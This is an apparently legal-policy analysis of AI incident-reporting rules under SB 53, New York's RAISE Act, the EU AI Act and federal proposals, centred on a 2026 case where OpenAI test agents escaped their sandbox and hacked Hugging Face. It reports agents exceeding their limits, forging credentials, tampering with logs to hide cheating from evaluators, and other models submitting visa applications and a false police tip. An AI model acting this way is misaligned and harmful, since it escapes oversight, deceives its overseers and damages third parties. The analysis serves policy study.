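METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so their outside investigation doesn't settle that question. They also worked within a fixed period, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local gives as 26 June to 13 July. Both start dates fall after the first warnings.

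### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local quotes no further reasoning from him. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This statement describes the law's purpose but doesn't apply any of its four categories to the intrusion.

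For three of the categories the result is fairly clear:

- **Model weights.** OpenAI's accounts do not describe anyone taking or altering model weights, and in any case nobody was hurt.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents, but this category requires death or bodily injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct on the statute's list. But nobody died, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

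All of this assumes that SB 53 covered the models. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for its training compute, so outsiders cannot check it against the threshold of 10^26 operations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it now.

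Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the intrusion. He still called SB 53 strong when KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, but he said the work was not finished.

### Could the deception category have applied?

Deception is the only category that does not require injury, and official discussion of the case largely omitted it. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A client note from the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), had included the deception category nine months earlier.

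Bauer-Kahan left it out too. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she says that loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. She merges two parts of the statute, since a single injury is enough for loss of control to count. Her broader complaint, that the law has "gaping holes", doesn't depend on this mistake.

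OpenAI's report contains some evidence of deception aimed at its controls or monitoring. Models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and they stated this aim explicitly in their written reasoning. METR's investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A developer could argue that the evaluator is a program for scoring answers, so fooling it does not subvert a control or a monitor. This argument is weaker for the activity logs, which exist so that people can see what an agent did.

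The forged credentials are probably even better evidence. Between 13 and 19 July, agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service and used them to get deeper into its network. The agents deceived a computer rather than a person, but the computer belonged to OpenAI and the check they defeated was certainly a control. The statute does not define "deceptive techniques", so it could also be read narrowly to require that a person be misled.

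KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that. In the version the California State Assembly summarised, it applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on the software it had supplied for each task. Nothing suggests that it designed the test to make agents falsify records or use forgery to get into its own infrastructure. If the exception covered every deception during any test, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant.

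The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, which supports finding that it did. OpenAI also called the episode a "warning shot" for the world and described it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. On the other hand, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, so the behaviour may be weak evidence about the products people use.

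There was therefore an arguable case for reporting under this category, but a developer could decline in good faith to do so. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published the evidence of log tampering. Unless OpenAI had shared that evidence privately, his office could not have considered it, and only OpenAI could have applied the deception test in July.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara dated 18 September. The brief's summary doesn't give the notice's date, contents or legal basis. KQED adds only that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. The notice doesn't show that OpenAI thought EU law required it, since a company facing fines based on its global turnover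 might well report a doubtful case to be safe.

Whether the intrusion was a "serious incident" under the AI Act depends mostly on whether it caused "serious harm to property". Hugging Face had to replace credentials and repair dozens of servers, and it lost control of private code. A regulator could call that serious. The intrusion could also count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations if the agents reached personal data. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which does not rule out narrower access.

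The Act's duties may not cover the research model that did most of the damage, because they fall on companies that put models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release it. The case for a duty is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public and whose agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face. For companies that signed the Code of Practice, the Code sets a separate reporting period for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits these facts better than any of the harms in Article 3(49).

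### The broader federal definitions

The federal guidance on control incidents came out three months too late to apply to this case, but the case easily meets its definition, because agents took significant action that nobody had instructed and broke through the limits on their task. By that standard, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

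The guidance excludes actions that an adversary directs, but that exclusion should not apply here. An agent hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The message came from one of OpenAI's own agents, and the definition expressly covers several agents acting together.

Representative Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would probably have required a report too. It covers behaviour showing that a model is attempting to deceive evaluators, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, and OpenAI's agents did all three.

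The bill's evaluation exception is narrower than California's. It applies only if the behaviour arose solely through a test designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI could argue each point. A hacking test does elicit unauthorised access, and the company has its figures on how much better the models behave inside ChatGPT. But it would have to meet all three conditions, and the attack on Hugging Face went well outside the test.

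The Moran bill would require a developer to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred. If the responders' findings of 27 June counted as OpenAI's knowledge, a report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the Hugging Face compromise. If the May sighting counted, the report would have been due in early June. It would have made a difference only if the Department of Commerce had read it, understood the danger and persuaded OpenAI to stop a test that OpenAI's own staff had allowed to continue.

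The bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report a seriously dangerous event that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck or someone else's action prevented. It would have no duty under this clause if its own safeguards stopped the event. This is narrower than the federal guidance, which can count an event as a near miss even if safeguards worked.

### The other cases

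OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models had not broken out of any containment, because the outside firm running the test had left the internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The organisations' names also closely resembled those of the fictional targets.

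Two later Anthropic cases involved no hacking. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, over time, submitted 20 incomplete applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Several of the remaining cases are poorly dated. The intervals for the Australian and Google cases come only from the Mitiga executive's opinion article in TechRadar. A dash in the table marks a date that the accounts named in this section do not give.

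| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected told | Public disclosure, and by whom | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | – | – | – | 20 July, OpenAI | No injury reported; deception unclear |
| OpenAI: agents hijacked a German website | May | – | – | September, Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | – | – | 84 days after the breach | – | No injury reported; privacy law might apply if agents reached personal data |
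| Anthropic: three organisations breached | – | 21–30 July, in the log review | After the review | 30 July, Anthropic | No injury reported; a misconfigured test, not deception |
| Anthropic: US visa forms | May and August | – | –, by Anthropic | October, Anthropic | No; the State Department said its systems were never compromised |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 72 days later, about 28 September | Early October | October, Anthropic | No; the model misled the police, not its developer |
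| Google: Gemini breached three companies | May | – | – | About September, when Google confirmed it | No injury reported |
| Meta: access to outside organisations' systems | – | – | – | Between late July and September, Meta | No injury reported |

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but the results would have been the same under their categories. EU law might have covered some of the break-ins as serious harm to property, but probably not the visa forms.

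No account of these cases mentions an injury, or a loss close to a billion dollars. A law that applies mostly after such harm occurs will not cover them, however promptly developers comply. The cases also came mostly from testing and other internal work, where the people affected had no relationship with the developer and no reason to expect its agents to affect them.

Whether an incident became public depended on who happened to notice it and chose to disclose it. Hugging Face announced its own breach, Reuters found the German case, and, according to GovAI, independent researchers and government evaluators also brought incidents to light. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted containment failures and warned that other developers' silence was little evidence that they had had none. By October, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too.

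A report to California's Office of Emergency Services is not a public announcement, so a list compiled from the news might omit incidents that did meet the threshold. The cases can therefore show which incidents the law missed, but not how many it covered.

Anthropic's log review is perhaps the strongest evidence for wider reporting, because the company had missed three intrusions until it learned from another company's disclosure what to look for. With wider reporting, Google and Meta might have learned this sooner, but a confidential report to a state office would not have informed any of the three companies unless officials passed the information on.

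### Proposals to widen the definitions

GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In California the near-miss change would matter more, because a law that still required an injury would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, even if it named internal testing. In the EU, a statement that reporting covers internal use would remove the doubt about models that a developer never releases.

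Other recommendations in the brief also address problems that arose in 2026. GovAI wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which Hugging Face lacked when it disclosed its breach. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious events, without the limits that METR and Redwood accepted. It recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. According to TechRadar, companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so if Google did take four months to notify victims, they may have already deleted their evidence. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours for candid early reports and requiring developers to plan repairs and share lessons across the industry.

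OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Mission Local. The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047. Mission Local does not specify which changes OpenAI now wants, and a general call for a stronger law commits the company to very little.

At the hearing, Anthropic's Guru questioned the compute threshold because one of the models in her company's three cases was not a frontier model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) go much further, arguing that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, whose danger depends on how much autonomy they have, where people use them and which tools they can operate. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

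The original developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties for every company in the chain that deploys a model. They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them and investigate incidents, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. OpenAI's tampered logs illustrate the problem. If agents can falsify the record, a wider definition will produce some inaccurate reports.

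Extending duties this far would burden a small firm that connects an open model to a payment system, because it would have to judge for itself whether its agent was autonomous enough to count. None of the incidents in the table needed this change to become visible, since all of them involved large developers. The change addresses a danger that is mostly absent from the 2026 record, perhaps because nobody has to report it.

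Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, responded in early September by calling on companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify. They said the framework would not replace government action, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Their proposal would not change the definition of a reportable incident in any of the three states.

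### Objections and the state of legislation

The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point about ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Stealing employee records from an AI company is a serious crime, but the state would learn nothing about dangerous models from a report of it. That is a good reason to define the event by what the model did, as the federal guidance does, but not to wait for an injury.

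Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, said after the intrusion that he did not regret opposing the bill and that Washington was the better place to regulate. He wants an AI Safety Institute to oversee reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident. Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Yet neither Mission Local nor KTVU, both writing in September, reported a bill to amend the law's definition of an incident.

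Members of Congress had made more proposals, but the Moran bill (H.R. 9477), the one with a detailed definition, had not advanced. In August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as only introduced. By then Moran had joined Representative Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The act would also require incident reports.

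A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

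The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would require incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would override state law for only three functions and leave states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. If a bill of this kind passed with a definition as narrow as SB 53's, states might lose the power to correct it. A definition closer to Moran's would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, without California having to amend its law.

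## What must be reported, to whom and by when

Once an event meets a law's definition, the developer must work out when the reporting period began, which office to tell and what to put in the report. A hypothetical incident in early 2027, when New York's law will be in force, shows how much the answers differ.

On Monday 1 March an AI agent under test leaves its sandbox and breaks into the systems of a company that runs drug-dosing software for hospitals in Albany and Dublin. The agent uses a frontier model that its developer already sells in Europe. At 9 a.m. on 2 March the developer's security staff receive an alert about the break-in, but they know of no injury. At 9 a.m. on 4 March the software company calls to say that the agent altered dosing records and that a patient in each city is seriously ill. On 9 March, after checking the logs, the developer's managers formally conclude that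 this was a critical safety incident.

### When the reporting period begins

California allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, does not define discovery. On 2 March the developer knew only about a break-in, which is not reportable in California without an injury. The most natural starting date is therefore 4 March, which makes the report due on 19 March. A developer that wanted more time could argue that it knew only of a break-in and two sick patients until 9 March, when its managers concluded that these amounted to a critical safety incident. The deadline would then be 24 March.

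New York leaves much less room for that argument. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The phone call on 4 March almost certainly supplied those facts, so the report is due at 9 a.m. on Sunday 7 March, two days before the managers reach their conclusion. If only a formal determination counted, the deadline would be 12 March, and a slower investigation would delay it further.

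The New York statute joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one governs. A lawyer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, but then the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect. National Law Review (2026) advises developers to assess whether that trigger has been met while investigating, because they cannot assume that reporting can wait for final confirmation.

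Comparisons of the two laws tend to focus on the stated deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days, a difference of 12 days. In the example, the difference could be as much as 17 days because the developer has some control over when "discovery" happens under California's law.

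It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the team had seen. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, the reporting period can begin before anyone with authority to file a report knows of the problem. National Law Review suggests recording when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. It also recommends naming backup personnel, which seems sensible because deadlines can fall on weekends.

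| Rule | What starts the period | Start in the example | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the critical safety incident | 4 March, on the most natural reading | 19 March |
| New York | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 7 March, 9 a.m. |
| California and New York, imminent danger | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 5 March, 9 a.m. |
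| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 March | 7 March |
| EU Code of Practice, serious harm to health | Awareness of the model's involvement | 4 March | 19 March |
| Moran bill, not yet law | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 2 March | 9 March |

### The 24-hour rule

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a developer discovers that an incident has put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. In the example, other patients might still receive wrong doses on 4 March, so the developer would have to alert an authority by the next morning.

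The authority that receives an urgent warning need not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. This is sensible because a police force or health agency can contact a hospital more quickly than an office that collects reports about AI. Neither statute provides that the urgent warning replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would make both.

The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, which for a loss of control means that someone has died or been injured. On 2 March the agent had reached a network that controlled drug doses, and a warning might have prevented both injuries. The rule did not yet apply, because the developer knew of no harm. It could have applied before the first injury if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that met the separate deception category. Otherwise, the rule mostly helps prevent further injuries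 after the first.

### The European sequence

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the numbers for companies that have signed it, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives them as follows:

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
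|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights to an outside location | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company does not need proof that the model caused the harm, and for a death or an infrastructure disruption, a reasonable suspicion is enough. Like New York's reasonable-belief trigger, this prevents a company from delaying its report until an investigation ends.

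The Code requires a faster report for a theft of model weights than for a death, probably because a stolen model or a failed power grid can go on causing harm while officials wait, whereas tracing a death to a model can take longer. But a death may also be the first sign of a continuing danger, and the Code has no equivalent of the American 24-hour rule.

In the example, the break-in is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due on 7 March. The harm to the patients must be reported by 19 March. If the Dublin patient died on 10 March and the developer learned of it that day, the developer would have until 20 March to report the death. The two-day deadline would apply only if the damage to the hospitals' systems was irreversible, which is unlikely if they could restore their records from a backup. According to act legal, a company may group similar incidents if it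 meets the deadline for the earliest.

After the initial report, the developer must send updated information every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the developer filed on 7 March and resolved the incident on 1 June, its updates would be due on 4 April, 2 May and 30 May, and its final report on 31 July. California and New York do not require follow-up reports. A developer that learns more after filing there "may file an amended report", but does not have to, even if its first report was incomplete.

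A company that has not signed the Code still has to report without undue delay. It could argue that 20 days was reasonable in a particular case, though a regulator would probably compare that with the Code's periods.

The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a set of fields that follow Commitment 9 and a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Companies that haven't signed the Code can presumably use it too, since Article 55 also binds them. The firm act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is minor, but officials who receive several versions of the same report need to know which one is current.

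### What goes into the report

California and New York require the same four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer could meet these requirements in a page. The European report is much longer. The report under the Moran bill, a U.S. House bill, falls between the two in length and has to include only what the developer knows when it files.

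| Information | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or best estimates | When the developer discovered the information |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Model involved and chain of events | Description of the incident, behaviour or capability |
| Harm and significance | Reasons the incident qualifies | Harm, and who suffered it | Known or suspected implications for national security or public safety |
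| Evidence | Not listed | Material showing the model's involvement | Not listed |
| Cause | Not listed | Root-cause analysis, including the inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Any known or suspected attacker, vulnerability or safeguard failure |
| Response | Not listed | What the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to authorities | Steps to reduce the risk, in supplemental reports |
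| Wider pattern | Whether internal use was involved | Related patterns found in monitoring, including data on near misses | Not listed |

The European company can omit the root-cause analysis and the wider pattern from its initial report. It must supply the other items to the best of its knowledge and record what is missing. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

A short form helps when a developer has only three days to file. In the example, the developer could give New York the date, the injuries and a basic account by 7 March, but it might not know how the agent left the sandbox until much later. But the states do not require anyone to supply the missing details afterwards, so an official who reads that an agent altered dosing records cannot tell whether other developers' sandboxes have the same flaw. New York could fix this. Morrison Foerster notes that the office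 administering the RAISE Act has broad power to make rules and may impose additional reporting requirements.

### Who receives it

In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for confidential reports. New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services. The state had launched its RAISE Portal by late November 2026, more than a month before the duty to report begins. In the EU, providers report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

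Members of the public can use the same state reporting channels, and presumably so can a company whose servers an agent has attacked. This would be useful in cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim detected the attack before the developer did. But the form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an outsider may not know which model was responsible, let alone how much compute went into training it. Both offices must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

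California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. New York's reporting section has no similar provision. One of Anthropic's three breaches in 2026 involved a model below the threshold, so California's provision covers a real case.

Under the Code of Practice, outsiders report to the company first, through channels that signatories must provide. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they also wanted the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The Commission launched one in November 2025. The chairs also recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, since long technical reports are of little use without people who can assess them.

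#### What the offices can pass on

Reports in both states are exempt from public-records requests. In California, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. New York's office may send them to other governmental entities and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Other AI developers are not among the listed recipients in either state.

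This limits what the industry can learn from a report. If the agent in the example escaped through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, every developer using that software would want to know at once. The state could warn them indirectly through a federal agency, or publish general advice, but the reporting provisions set up no procedure for either. They instead require an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information for state leaders, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A New York incident from March 2027 might therefore appear ten months later as part of a total in an official summary.

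Confidentiality may also stop someone from using a detailed account of how an agent escaped to repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the flaw. That justifies withholding technical details for a time, but it is a weaker reason for keeping secret that the incident happened once the repairs are done.

### Can one report satisfy several laws?

A report to California does not meet New York's reporting requirement, and neither state's reporting section allows a European report as a substitute. The developer in the example would therefore have to file at least three reports. Much of the text could be the same, because the European report covers nearly everything the states require.

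The states can let a developer meet its reporting duty by complying with a federal standard instead. Each office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter, and the document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer must first declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates state law if it then fails to meet that standard.

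New York also requires the developer to send its office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities. California's section has no such requirement, so after designating a federal rule, the state might learn of an incident only if federal officials chose to pass on the report.

The different deadlines make designation harder. A seven-day federal deadline would be shorter than California's but more than twice as long as New York's. New York might accept the federal law if it covered many more events, but the longer deadline would make it difficult to argue that the law is "substantially equivalent."

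Harmonisation with other countries is less developed. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align "wherever possible" with the OECD's common reporting framework. That could eventually make the forms more similar, but a developer would still have to report to each authority separately. A company that also provides a high-risk system built on its model may have to file a separate report under Article 73 of the Act.

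### Keeping the evidence

An investigation can continue after the records it depends on have been deleted. If the developer in the example kept its logs for 90 days, the period that TechRadar called typical, it would delete the logs from 1 March on 30 May, two months before the final European report was due on 31 July.

Under the Code, companies must keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. They would therefore have to keep a final report dated 31 July 2027 until at least 31 July 2032. According to the Code's recitals, information about events that could lead to an incident is often scattered, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of the incident. Signatories therefore need a system for tracking relevant information before an incident occurs.

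The reporting sections in California and New York set no retention period for incident evidence. A developer could file its four items on time and then delete the logs, unless another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep them. The omission is serious when an agent has altered some of the logs, because investigators may need to compare them with other copies.

The federal guidance of 16 October 2026 goes further than the states, but it is voluntary. The NSA lists it in *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance advises organisations to preserve model weights, and the environments used to train, test or deploy the model, to the extent needed to investigate. The environments help investigators because a log may show that an agent reached the internet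 but not which setting allowed this.

The same guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent cannot leave files or hidden access for a later agent. But a developer that deletes each virtual machine after a test could also destroy the evidence. To follow both pieces of advice, the developer would have to save a copy of the machine before deleting it, at least when a monitor has raised an alert.

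### The federal demand for immediate reports

In October 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that reporting was mandatory, but did not make clear which law required it. President Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Its first action followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model being tested had submitted visa applications to the State Department.

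The task force called notification and repair a critical national security duty and said they were not optional, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Companies were to report every security breach immediately, work with the institutions affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from the task force's leaders that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

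Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the available account of the demand specified no sanctions or way to monitor compliance. RMF24 also found no stated penalty.

The demand probably does not create a legal duty by itself. A federal body ordinarily needs authority from Congress to impose one on private companies, and in September Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also seemed to treat the matter as still unsettled, since on 17 October he cited the visa incident as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026).

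A developer still has good reasons to comply. It may want government contracts, and it would not want to explain to the director of national intelligence why it had kept an incident secret. But this pressure is less predictable than a statute, because a company cannot tell which events are serious enough to report or how many hours it has to report them "immediately".

The task force is supposed to develop a clearer process. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which Stan says began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, will build a system to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting.

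Including jailbreaks could make the reporting system very large. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and users of popular chatbots try them constantly. The task force would have to set a threshold for reporting or accept regular totals instead of individual reports.

Until the task force sets rules, the guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA offers the most detailed federal procedure. Under it, organisations should meet any existing legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The guidance also recommends telling the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. In the example, a developer that followed the guidance would contact the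 two centres about the break-in on 2 March without waiting to learn whether anyone was hurt.

The guidance sets no fixed deadline for sharing information, which is another reason a state could not easily designate it as a substitute for its own rule.

### Deadlines in the federal bills

In the example, the unauthorised access alone would probably count as reportable activity under Representative Moran's bill. The seven days would begin on 2 March, before the developer knew of any injury, and the report to the Secretary of Commerce would be due on 9 March. The bill allows more time than New York's law, but the period starts sooner. Without the injuries, New York might never receive a report.

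Commerce would also have to require faster reports of activity that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill leaves the deadline to the department. After receiving such a report, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. PYMNTS describes this step as applying to the most serious incidents.

The bill sets a separate 30-day limit for informing Congress, but its literal wording applies that limit only to supplemental reports. Commerce would then have no deadline for passing on an ordinary first report. This may be a drafting error, since it makes little sense to tell Congress about an update to a report it has not heard about.

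Other proposals would set a 72-hour deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would do so, whereas the discussion draft before it allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the earlier draft with Representative Lori Trahan, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A developer might then file one report in the United States instead of several.

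Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and that registered outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The evaluators' duty would give the government a source other than the developer, but it would help only if evaluators had enough access to notice the danger. They might also miss an agent that escaped between scheduled reviews.

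### General duties that may also apply

Older securities and data-breach laws may also require disclosure. If the developer in the example were publicly traded and decided on Monday 8 March that the incident was material to investors, it would have to disclose the incident by Friday 12 March under the four-business-day rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The disclosure would have to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the developer's business and finances.

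The duty to report begins when the company decides that the incident is material, rather than when the break-in occurs. SEC rules require the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rules concern incidents that endanger the company's own information systems or data, so when a developer's agent attacks somebody else, the victim may have the clearer duty to disclose. A privately held developer has no duty under these rules.

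An SEC disclosure is public, unlike a report to Cal OES or DIGIT, so investors could learn about an incident while the state offices were still treating their reports as confidential. Investors would learn mainly about the financial effects, and perhaps little about why the agent behaved as it did.

State data-breach laws require notice to the people whose information was exposed, and some also require notice to regulators. Federal laws add duties for some companies in healthcare and finance. In the example, the altered dosing records contain medical information, so the hospitals or their software supplier might have to notify patients. To do that properly, they would need to know which records the agent had opened, and some of that information might exist only in the developer's logs.

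## Standing disclosures and the penalties for silence or falsehood

The developer writes its own incident report, and the state office that receives it has little other information about the event. The office can compare the report with documents the developer had to produce earlier. Suppose the developer in the dosing example reports that its agent escaped through a flaw nobody could have foreseen. Officials can look up what the developer had promised to do about escapes and which risks it had found before releasing the model.

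California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same set of documents:

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who can read it | What the developer or state may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Anyone | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law |
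| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | At or before release of a model | Anyone | Same as above |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | At or before release of a model | Anyone | Same as above |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Authorised state staff | The whole document, from public-records requests |
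| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | State staff; anyone can see the list of registered companies | Contact details, from the published list |

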